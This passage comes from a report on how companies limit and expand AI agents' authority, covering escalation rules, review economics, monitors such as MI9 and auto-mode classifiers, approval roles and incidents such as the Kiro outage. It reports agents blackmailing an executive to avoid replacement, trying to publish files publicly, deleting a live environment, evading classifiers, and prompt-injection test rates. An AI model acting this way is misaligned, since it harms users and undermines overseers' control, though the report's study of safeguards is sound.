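| Information | The invoice, purchase order and delivery record | Both account numbers, and the supplier's telephone number from the company's own records | The refused calls and the task the agent was doing |
| Deadline | The end of the next working day | Two working days | 15 minutes |
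| Default | The invoice stays unmarked | The old account stays on file and the invoice stays unpaid | The run ends and the scheduler cancels the credential |

The default response to an unanswered escalation matters most when people are busy. If silence counted as consent, every new bank account would go through unchecked in a week when the clerk was ill. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes software that can permit, deny, hold or escalate a request, and only "permit" lets the action go ahead. A held invoice may lose an early-payment discount, but sending escalations to a second person makes this less likely.

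The information also affects whether the recipient can catch an error. A forged invoice may carry the forger's telephone number, so the clerk needs the number from the company's own records. She should also see the documents themselves, because an agent's summary may leave out the detail that would have worried her.

### What should trigger a referral

| Trigger | What the software needs | What it can miss |
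|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible | A list of actions that nobody can undo | Reversible errors that people notice too late |
| The amount is large | A number in the request | A large sum split into small ones |
| The action is new | A log of earlier actions | Wrong actions that look routine |
| The action is outside the task's purpose | A judgement about what the task includes | Errors within the task |
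| The agent is uncertain | A report from the agent | Confident errors |

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for agents to refer every one to a person. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its public API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, Claude classified the calls, and almost half came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The share would probably be higher in a department that pays suppliers.

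Amounts are easy to check, but a limit on single invoices doesn't stop three €9,000 invoices from the same forger. The manufacturer could add a limit on each supplier's weekly total. A check for novelty would catch the forger's first invoice if the supplier were new to the company, but not if the invoice imitated a regular supplier's.

Purpose is harder for software to judge. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do. The attempt partly served the user's purpose, which was to share the report, but it would have made the report public. A company can often avoid having software judge purpose by using a simpler trigger, such as any transfer to an outside site.

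Another clear trigger for escalation is an agent having to guess which item a request refers to. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The invoice agent could face the same problem if a clerk asked it to withdraw "the duplicate" and two invoices matched. Software can check whether the request or an earlier record identifies the invoice, without relying on the agent to report its doubts.

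### When a review is worth its cost

As with the earlier checks, a review pays for itself when the chance of error (p), the reviewer's catch rate (d) and the loss (L) multiply to more than its cost (c). The agent should therefore escalate an action when

p > c / (d × L).

Suppose a wrong action costs $10,000 and a review costs $4:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches (d) | Escalate if the chance of error is above |
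|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 5% | 0.8%, or 1 in 125 |

The bottom row is close to the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers stopped dangerous commands late in their sessions.

An action with a 0.5% chance of error has an expected loss of $50. A $4 review saves $40 on average if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, but only $2.50 if the reviewer catches 5%. The second review costs more than it saves, but the action still isn't safe to run without review, because the company would lose about $50 on average either way. It should improve the review or take the action away from the agent.

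Some actions aren't worth taking even after a review. Suppose an action is worth $30 to the company but has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $10,000. The expected loss is $100. If a good reviewer reduces that to $20 and the review costs $4, the company still gains about $6. If a weaker reviewer reduces it only to $95, the agent should not take the action.

Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. If that happens in 2% of cases and each refusal costs $100 in delay, it adds an average of $2 to the cost of each review and raises the threshold for the better reviewer from 0.05% to 0.075%. The company usually won't be able to estimate p this precisely. It can audit past actions of one kind and use their error rate, but that average is a poor guide to an unusual case.

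### How many cases people can review

Suppose a company's agents take 12,000 actions a day and escalate 1% of them. Reviewing those 120 cases at three minutes each takes one person six hours. If a new trigger doubles the share to 2%, the company needs twelve hours of review or has to cut the time per case to 90 seconds. If it escalated only irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's classification, review would take 4.8 hours at three minutes per case.

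Waiting times grow faster than the workload. With 120 cases in an eight-hour day, the reviewer is busy 75% of the time. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 9 minutes. With 150 cases, a quarter more, she is busy 94% of the time and the average wait is about 45 minutes, five times as long. After such an increase, a deadline that worked last month may trigger the default for much of the day.

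When more cases meet the threshold than people can review, the company has to rank them. If all reviews take about the same time, reviewers use their time best by taking the cases with the highest p × d × L. The company should hold or refuse any remaining case where the possible loss is serious. Letting those cases run because the queue is full would give the agent more authority in practice without anyone having decided to.

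### When agents stop by themselves

Agents already refer some decisions to people without a fixed trigger. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that its questions increase faster with complexity than users' interruptions do. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, again classified by Claude, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of stops, tried to clarify a vague request in 13%, asked for approval or confirmation in 11%, and asked for missing credentials or access in 12%. Asking for access is much safer than searching for a key, but the person asked may grant more access than the task needs.

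Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often Claude asks. The figures also don't include the times when Claude should have asked and didn't. A company needs to know how often an agent fails to ask before relying on its questions instead of a fixed trigger.

Instructions can make agents stop more often. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as granting someone access to a house when two people might fit the name. Agents got one of three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third required it if the agent couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

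Another model scored each run for safety from 0 to 3. The option to quit alone raised the average score by 0.17, and the explicit instructions raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on a scale of the same length. Results differed greatly between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5's score rose by 0.33, and it quit 12%. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the explicit instructions, and its score fell slightly.

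Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that companies can add such instructions to existing agents immediately. But the tasks were designed to make agents fail, so the small loss of helpfulness may not carry over to ordinary work. Most agents scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before they were told they could quit, so quitting couldn't lower their scores much. An invoice agent that stopped on 72% of routine invoices would be useless. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Explicit instructions still seem worth adding because they take almost no effort to add, but some models ignored them, so they can't replace a limit that software enforces.

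When the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's software returns to manual approval, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended.

Ordinary false alarms should rarely trigger this limit. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 false blocks. But an agent that keeps overreaching may get an action through before the limit applies. The classifier missed 17% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's small test. If each of three such attempts had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower when the attempts are similar, because a classifier that catches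 one is likely to catch the next. The limit also returns the decision to the user, who may not be paying enough attention to catch what the classifier would.

In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) tested whether an escalation channel reduces deliberate harm. The experiment reused a scenario from Anthropic in which an agent handles email at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive plans to replace the agent and is having an affair. Gomez ran ten models more than 60,000 times in total and counted how often they blackmailed the executive. Without a countermeasure, they did so in about 39% of runs. With an escalation channel that was outside the executive's control and guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1%.

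That is a very large reduction, but it comes from one invented scenario with an unusual kind of pressure. The guaranteed pause removed much of that pressure, so a channel that only forwards a message might achieve less. The models may also have recognised the scenario as a test. The experiment doesn't show whether an escalation channel would stop an agent that is trying to finish its task, such as an invoice agent that changes a price to make two documents match.

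### How a rule decays

Suppose a manager has approved a limit of €10,000, above which a clerk must confirm an invoice. A long-standing supplier sends an invoice for €10,400 every month, and the clerk confirms it every time. She asks for an exception, and the engineer raises that supplier's limit to €11,000. Raising the limit for another supplier's €11,800 invoice then looks like a small step. If each exception raises the limit by 10%, eight of them take it from €10,000 to about €21,400. Nobody has compared €21,400 with the €10,000 the manager approved, because each exception was judged against the one before it.

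Automated reviewers can mistake a user's approval of one action for consent to a later, similar one. This happened in some of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A good escalation rule can also look useless. At a threshold of 0.05%, 1,999 of every 2,000 borderline cases are harmless, so a reviewer who sees 120 a day will see a harmful one about every 17 working days. Her approval rate will be close to 100% even if she reads everything carefully, and her colleagues may conclude that the referrals waste time. She also has little to keep her alert. If she goes from catching 80% of the harmful cases to catching 5%, most of the referrals will no longer be worth the time they take, and the company may drop the rule instead of fixing the review.

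Planted errors help with both problems because they give the reviewer something to find and let the company measure d. The manufacturer can restrict each exception to a single invoice so that it doesn't become a precedent. If the same supplier needs three exceptions in a quarter, the manager has to change the limit in writing or stop granting them.

### Raising and lowering a level

The threshold also shows how much evidence an agent needs before it can work without a review. As before, an audit of n actions that finds no errors gives about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. Suppose a wrongly marked invoice costs its full amount, a review costs €4 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The manufacturer could then set these levels:

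| Level | What the agent marks without review | Error rate to rule out | Audited matches without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | | |
| 2 | Invoices of up to €1,000 | 0.5% | 600 |
| 3 | Invoices of up to €10,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |

The audited invoices should resemble those that the agent will handle at the new level. If 300 invoices a month are for between €1,000 and €10,000, it takes 20 months to collect 6,000 of them. Evidence therefore builds up most slowly for the invoices on which errors cost the most. The manufacturer could speed this up by running the agent on old invoices whose correct treatment is already known, as long as they include the kinds of error that the manufacturer is worried about. Once the evidence is complete, an accountable person decides whether to raise the level and records the reasons.

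Reductions in autonomy can be automatic. A mistaken reduction takes up some clerks' time until someone reverses it, whereas a mistaken increase may cost €10,000, so weaker evidence is enough for a reduction. Suppose an auditor checks 20 of the agent's matches each working day, and the agent drops a level as soon as she finds an error. If the error rate rises to 1%, she will find one after about 5 days on average. If it stays at 0.05%, the agent will drop a level by chance about once every 100 working days, which seems acceptable.

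The manufacturer might also lower the agent's autonomy level before an error appears, such as when a supplier replaces the model, the log stops recording, or the clerk fails a test with planted errors. The clerk's test matters because the manufacturer may have granted the level on the assumption that someone competent was checking the larger invoices.

### Authority that follows current evidence

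*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* turns this idea into a general design. It calls an agent's current limits "effective authority", but it means what the agent is allowed to do at that moment, not what it can do without a likely check. The limits can contract, recover and expand, but never beyond a ceiling that an accountable person has set. They depend on evidence in the following way:

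1. The software collects evidence about the agent, such as test results, and sets aside whatever has expired or doesn't apply to present conditions.
2. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, for instance that the agent is reliable at a certain task.
3. A policy, also set by people, converts those claims into limits on actions, amounts and autonomy.
4. Each change in the limits gets a new version number, and the software refuses any action that it approved under an older one.

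The distinction between expired and inapplicable evidence is useful. If the manufacturer's supplier replaces the model, the audit of 6,000 matches is still accurate, but it doesn't describe the agent that will run tonight. An audit may also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed, for example if it covered only domestic invoices and the company starts buying abroad.

The version numbers deal with delays between permission and action. Suppose the invoice agent gets permission at 1 a.m. to mark an invoice, the action waits in a queue, and an audit lowers the agent's limit at 2 a.m. Without a second check, the system could carry out the action at 3 a.m. under the old limit.

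The prototype governs a simulated trading agent. In one test, a person had set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed live orders of up to $10,000. Market conditions then moved outside those in which the agent had been evaluated. The prototype reduced the limit to $1,000 and let the agent only propose orders, not place them live. When the market returned to normal, it restored the earlier limits.

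In other tests, replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly had no effect. After a reduction in authority, the software refused an order that it had previously approved. With identical evidence, a cautious policy allowed $1,000 and no live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed $5,000 and kept live trading. People's appetite for risk therefore still determines much of the result.

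The 48 scenario tests show that the program follows its rules in prepared cases, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it would prevent. The prototype never increased authority gradually as evidence accumulated, never reduced it because of the agent's own behaviour, and never dealt with a real broker. Recalculating the limits took less than 4 microseconds, but that measurement came from a separate security configuration and excluded the time needed to gather evidence.

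The design also depends on someone listing the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. If nobody has listed "the clerk telephones the supplier" as an assumption, the software won't reduce the agent's authority when the calls stop. Restoring authority automatically makes sense after a market disruption, because the software can detect that the disruption has ended. After an unexplained error, a quiet week is poor evidence that the cause has gone, so a person should decide whether to restore the agent's authority.

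### Runtime authorization in MI9

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors an agent's actions and reduces its freedom in steps. The researchers developed it at Barclays but don't speak for the bank. The system first scores the agent from 0 to 3 on each of 12 capabilities, such as planning, memory and the ability to change its own goals. The total divided by 36 puts the agent in one of four tiers, and higher tiers get closer monitoring. The invoice agent might score 5 in total, which gives 0.14 and puts it in the lowest tier.

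That score would stay the same if the agent could change bank account numbers, because the index measures how independently an agent works and leaves out most of the damage the agent could do. The suggested scheme for choosing a response includes business impact as a separate factor. A company that used only the index could supervise a simple agent with dangerous permissions too loosely.

While the agent runs, the software reconsiders the agent's permissions when its goal changes or its risk increases. The software can also check sequences of actions. In one example, a bank transfer requires a manager's approval within 60 seconds, and a missed deadline counts as a violation. This rule has a trigger, a recipient and a deadline, but the deadline is very short. In the queue of 120 cases a day, about 69% would still be waiting after 60 seconds, and a manager who did answer in time would hardly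 have had time to phone anyone.

Wang and colleagues propose four levels of containment:

- The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and people approve high-risk decisions.
- It finishes its current task but can't make new plans until someone has reviewed it.
- It loses certain tools, or keeps them only for reading.
- It moves to an isolated environment where its tools return simulated results.

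They prefer these steps to an immediate shutdown because stopping an agent halfway can itself cause harm. A trading agent, for example, might have bought an asset but not yet made the trade meant to offset the risk. The third level would probably suffice for the invoice agent, which could go on comparing documents and drafting emails while clerks marked the invoices.

The system also compares an agent's recent behaviour with its past behaviour under the same goal, using a threshold that adapts to earlier variation. This could reveal a sudden change. But if the agent's behaviour shifts a little each week and the baseline shifts with it, the software may treat the result as normal. Comparing current behaviour with the behaviour the manager originally approved would guard against that.

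Google's Gemini models generated the evaluation's 1,033 synthetic scenarios and the logs, and also judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations. A combination of two existing open-source tools detected 93.98%, and another combination detected 68.52%. The paper's text gives MI9's lead over the better alternative as 5.55 percentage points, but its table implies 5.83. MI9 blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations while they were happening, which may be the more important figure. The two alternatives blocked 11.6% and 2.0%.

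These results are weak evidence about real agents. The alternatives didn't receive the records of goals and reasoning that MI9 was designed to use, and many of the scenarios depended on such records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 needs testing in live use and can't monitor internal steps that an agent's supplier doesn't reveal.

### Withdrawing a model from use

A company may have to take back authority from a whole model at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with an internal model that could work for very long periods. A limited group was using the model under monitoring, and OpenAI paused access after observing unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured.

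It used the incidents to write new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action alone. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users also got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In July 2026 it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed.

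This is a much stronger basis for restoring authority than a quiet period, because OpenAI tested the safeguards against the failures that led to the pause. But it published no counts, and it judged the severity itself. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out. If OpenAI rated the severity low partly because of the timeout, it was judging the action partly by its lucky outcome, much as NASA's engineers took comfort from each safe return. OpenAI also notes that replayed sessions don't always follow the same course as the originals, so a clean result could be partly due to chance.

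The safeguards have also changed since the test. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative, and has been tuning it to interrupt users less without weakening it. Fewer interruptions may well make people take the remaining ones more seriously. The company would have to rerun the replay after each round of tuning to know that the safeguards are no weaker.

OpenAI could pause the model because only a limited group was using it. The manufacturer would find it harder to pause its invoice agent after two years, when few clerks could still match invoices by hand. It could keep that option by having clerks process one day's invoices each month without the agent. This would take some time, but it would keep the clerks in practice and show the manager how many people she would need if she had to switch the agent off.

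## Who approves, who owns and who answers

In the examples so far, the accounts-payable manager has decided what the invoice agent may do. She also gains whenever the agent does more, because her team saves time. The limits on the agent are more likely to hold if someone with less to gain can refuse to raise them, and if someone can stop the agent without her consent. The manufacturer could divide the work like this:

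| Role | Held by | Decides or does | Leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Accounts-payable manager | Requests authority for the agent and answers for its work | Approving her own requests |
| Approver | Financial controller | Grants, narrows or refuses each extension | Running the agent |
| Engineer | IT department | Changes the settings to match the approval | Deciding what the agent may do |
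| Security team | IT security | Keeps the register, compares it with the settings, stops the agent | Judging whether the business needs the extension |
| Board | Directors | Limits the total authority of all agents | Individual requests |

The business owner corresponds to Microsoft's "sponsor". Microsoft's "owner" is the engineer.

### The register

A register lists every agent and the facts needed to judge its authority. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that a company issue and track all agent identities and their permissions through one central system, so that it can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. The framework also recommends that each identity be unique and tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The manufacturer would do better to name a person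 than a department, because a department can't explain a decision.

The invoice agent's entry would list its business owner, its latest signed request, its current permissions and the other agents it can call. It should also list the supplier, the model and the approval mode, because these can change without the manufacturer doing anything.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, told Help Net Security that companies don't need a complete inventory to begin. He would start with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would hurt a company most, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. This is sensible advice for a company that has lost track of its agents, although Illumio sells software that enforces such limits. But a company that stops there won't know how much authority its agents have in total.

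### A request to raise the limit

The accounts-payable manager wants the invoice agent to mark invoices of up to €25,000 as matched without a clerk's review, instead of the current €10,000. About 60 invoices a month fall between the two amounts, and each review costs €4, so the change would save about €240 a month. As evidence, she attaches an audit of 6,000 of the agent's matches below €10,000, which found no errors.

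The financial controller doesn't run accounts payable, and the saving doesn't count towards her budget. She calculates that the audit supports about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.05%. At 0.05%, the agent would wrongly mark an average of 0.03 of the 60 larger invoices each month. A clerk who catches 80% of errors would stop 0.024 of these a month, worth €600 at €25,000 per invoice. So even if the agent handles large invoices as well as small ones, the evidence can't rule out a loss larger than the saving.

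She could refuse, but she first asks which errors would cost the full amount. A long-standing supplier will usually refund an overpayment, but a forger won't. For suppliers whose bank account has not changed in two years, she estimates the average cost of an error at €1,000. These suppliers send 40 of the 60 invoices, so the saving falls to €160 a month and the possible loss to €16.

The controller also calculates the most the agent could mark in one night. It may mark 250 invoices of up to €10,000 each, so its ceiling is €2.5 million. Raising the limit to €25,000 per invoice would raise the ceiling to €6.25 million. She allows at most 10 invoices above €10,000 a night, which limits the total to €2.65 million. Her approval covers only the long-standing suppliers and expires after six months.

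The security team then checks what the agent could do by combining the new limit with its other permissions, such as changing prices on purchase orders. The team also tests whether it can cancel the agent's credential and close the agent's session during a run. The engineer changes the limit only after these checks, and the security team adds the signed approval to the register.

The security team should be able to stop the agent without the manager's consent. An unnecessary stop delays a night's invoices by a day, while waiting for her to answer the phone could let more false invoices through. Restarting is less urgent, so it can require consent from both the manager and the controller. Nandakumara similarly makes the head of security responsible for how quickly a company can stop an agent.

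Every quarter, the board receives the combined ceiling for all agents, the change since the last report, and the share of that change with a recorded approval. The invoice agent's ceiling rose by €150,000. If 50 agents received similar increases, the total would rise by €7.5 million, although no single request would look large. The treasurer still releases the money, but probably relies on the agent's marks. The board should also know how many agents can delete live data or send personal data outside the company.

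### When one person holds every role

Suppose the accounts-payable manager holds all these roles. She wants the saving before the end of the quarter, and 6,000 matches without an error look to her like plenty of evidence. She approves the €25,000 limit for every supplier, and nobody asks what an error would cost or how far the nightly ceiling would rise. If the agent later marks a forged invoice, she has to decide whether to stop the agent, knowing her clerks would have to take over its work. She also writes the board's report, which may describe the savings and leave out the ceiling.

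This would not be trust creep, because she recorded her decision. The register would be complete and every extension would be signed. But no one who could safely refuse the request would have examined it.

Separating the roles also creates problems. A controller who takes the blame for errors but shares none of the savings may refuse too much, so the board should also see how many requests she refuses and how long they wait. Unless the auditor reports to her directly, she also depends on evidence from the people who want the extension, as NASA's senior reviewers did. A firm of ten people can't fill all five roles, but it could at least ask its outside accountant to approve any extension that involves money.

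Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome. He wants to keep the security team from becoming the owner by default when a company has named nobody else. The manufacturer can avoid that and still keep approval separate from ownership if the manager answers for the agent's work and the controller answers for whether the evidence justified the extension.

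Companies that contributed case studies to IMDA's framework divide the roles in different ways. For an agent system that drafts reports, PwC Singapore has a "use case owner" who is accountable for responsible use, a risk team that advises on access rights and controls, and a technical team that builds and monitors the system. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a new credential before each monthly run. The credential limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer, and hardware blocks anything else. The director therefore has to approve any increase in these limits, but may also be the person who needs the payroll finished on time.

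Another contributor, Dayos, uses an agent to handle IT requests. People make all "permission modifications", but the agent handles "access requests" automatically because Dayos considers them low in severity and fully reversible. A reviewer audits some of the automatic decisions every two weeks. The two categories seem to overlap, since granting an access request normally changes someone's permissions. The company can withdraw access later, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file that someone has already read. If such an agent could also grant requests from other agents, their authority could grow for two weeks before anyone checked. IMDA's case studies describe how companies assign these decisions but don't measure how many bad extensions of authority the arrangements prevent.

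### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage involving Kiro, its AI coding agent. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. According to Reuters, the newspaper said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

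Amazon confirms an outage of one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. It says the outage was brief, affected one region and prompted no customer inquiries. It attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

The two accounts have more in common than this suggests. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's report that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. Amazon doesn't deny that AI tools were involved, but called their involvement a coincidence.

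Amazon has a good argument that access was at fault. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whether an agent, a script or a person attempted it. But the agent's choice may still have mattered. Deleting a live environment is a drastic way to make a change, and an engineer with the same role might have tried something smaller. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the published statements include no comparison. If both accounts are accurate, the outage required a role that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose it.

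By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and users can configure which actions it may take. It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had allowed Kiro to proceed without asking. It is also unclear whether the role was too broad from the start or gained permissions over time. Only a gradual gain in permissions would be trust creep. A company can act before settling these questions if it has named one person who can narrow the role and another who can restrict the agent.

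Afterwards, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, and The Decoder reports that it also added staff training. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer. The reviewer could be a colleague with the same deadline, who wouldn't be independent. It's also unclear what "production access" covers. If the peer approves only the engineer's access to the live system and never sees the commands, Kiro could still delete the environment.

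The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false".

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week in March 2026. Amazon says only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

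If Amazon's account of the wiki is right, tighter permissions for the agent would not have prevented the mistake, because the engineer made the change. Bucci and Lu distinguish systems that influence decisions by giving advice from systems that exercise authority by taking actions. This distinction is less useful when people follow advice without checking it. A register limited to agents that can change something would leave out agents like this one, which only gave advice.

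### When a supplier changes the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would get the same default the following week.

Any default that an administrator had already set for the company stayed in place, and users who had chosen another default for themselves might see a single prompt asking whether to switch. Administrators can also disable auto mode entirely. The August announcement left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through cloud platforms, but Anthropic planned to make it their default later and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first.

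Anthropic argues that auto mode is at least as safe as having the average user click through requests. Besides its experiment with planted commands, Anthropic cites two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks suggest that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared.

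The other test is weaker evidence for auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypassPermissions mode, without the classifier, so nearly all of the protection seems to have come from the models themselves. Automated review made a clearer difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks against it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own reviewer.

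None of this shows whether the classifier is better than a company's own reviewers. Customers who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves also have to depart from the default.

Suppose the manufacturer's engineer uses Claude Code on a Team plan to maintain the link between the invoice agent and the accounting system. The controller approved this on condition that the engineer confirm each command that changes the link. Under the new default, the classifier lets some of these commands through without asking him, so the condition is no longer met. The coding agent's effective authority may have grown if he used to check each command carefully, or shrunk if he used to approve everything, since the classifier may then be the stronger check. In either case, the controller has not approved the new arrangement. The invoice agent's unattended runs are unaffected.

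The manufacturer should therefore treat the new default as a change that needs its own approval. A supplier that changes a default in effect both proposes and approves an extension. Anthropic doesn't know what the engineer's commands could damage, and it benefits when customers can leave its agents running for longer.

Anthropic gave notice and customers could refuse, but the person who sees the notice in the product may have no right to accept the change for the company. Even a notice to an administrator doesn't reach the approver unless someone forwards it. A week is also short for a company whose approver considers requests once a month. If nobody responds, the company has no record of a decision.

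Suppliers change their products too often for anyone to approve every update, so the manufacturer can limit fresh approval to updates that replace a check, add a tool or widen access. It can also fix the approval mode in its own settings, which keeps the old arrangement in place until the controller decides. She should decide quickly, because the old arrangement may be the less safe one. At PwC Singapore, the technical team monitors model changes and handles updates through the normal change process instead of leaving them to users. The manufacturer could include changes to default settings in a similar process and ask its suppliers for longer notice in their contracts.

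### What rules and guidance require

IMDA's framework covers most of the roles described above, but it is advice. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as guidance that recommends measures. The framework calls for an explicit escalation path when an agent needs more authority. As a rule of thumb, users should not give an agent more access than they have themselves, and the company should record what they delegate. The company should also define which changes trigger a review. This comes close to requiring fresh approval, but the company chooses the triggers.

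Bucci and Lu say more directly that if conditions create a need for authority beyond the original grant, any expansion should be subject to "explicit review, policy constraint, and accountability". Their text is an early, non-binding draft. NIST's concept paper on agents doesn't prescribe who must approve an increase in permissions. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes voluntary guidance on threats to agents and ways to reduce them.

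The EU AI Act is law, but its human oversight duties cover only AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Once Article 26 applies, organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that only matches invoices would probably fall outside both articles. Neither article requires a company to approve a system again when it gains permissions. The Act does require a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but this checks that the system still complies with the Act and doesn't establish whether a manager decided to extend its authority.

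| Text | Legal force | Response to growing authority |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Advice | Escalate requests for more access, record delegation, review the changes the company has chosen |
| Bucci and Lu | Early draft | Explicit review of any expansion |
| NIST's concept paper on agents | Draft | No approval procedure |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems once they apply | Human oversight, but no fresh approval for each extension |

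### Named responsibility

Nandakumara, a vendor executive, says financial regulators are the furthest ahead in asking for a named person. In his summary, the UK's senior managers regime and APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, both expect someone to be accountable for AI outcomes. The UK regime, which was not written for AI agents, requires financial firms to assign areas of responsibility to individual senior managers. Regulators can take action against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area.

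Such a rule doesn't itself require approval each time an agent's authority grows. But a senior manager who can't explain how an agent came to approve payments would find it hard to show that she took reasonable steps, so she has a personal reason to insist on recorded approvals. She also needs the power to refuse an extension and have an agent stopped, or she will be answering for decisions she couldn't influence.

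To find out what went wrong, a company also needs to know who decided what. Bucci and Lu want records to show both an action and the basis on which the system authorised it. Suppose the invoice agent marks a forged invoice for €18,000 from a new supplier. The log shows the action, the register shows that the controller allowed such amounts only for long-standing suppliers, and the settings history shows that the engineer left out this condition. The manufacturer can correct the setting and check the engineer's other changes. The accounts-payable manager still answers for the agent's work, but removing her would not have fixed the fault.
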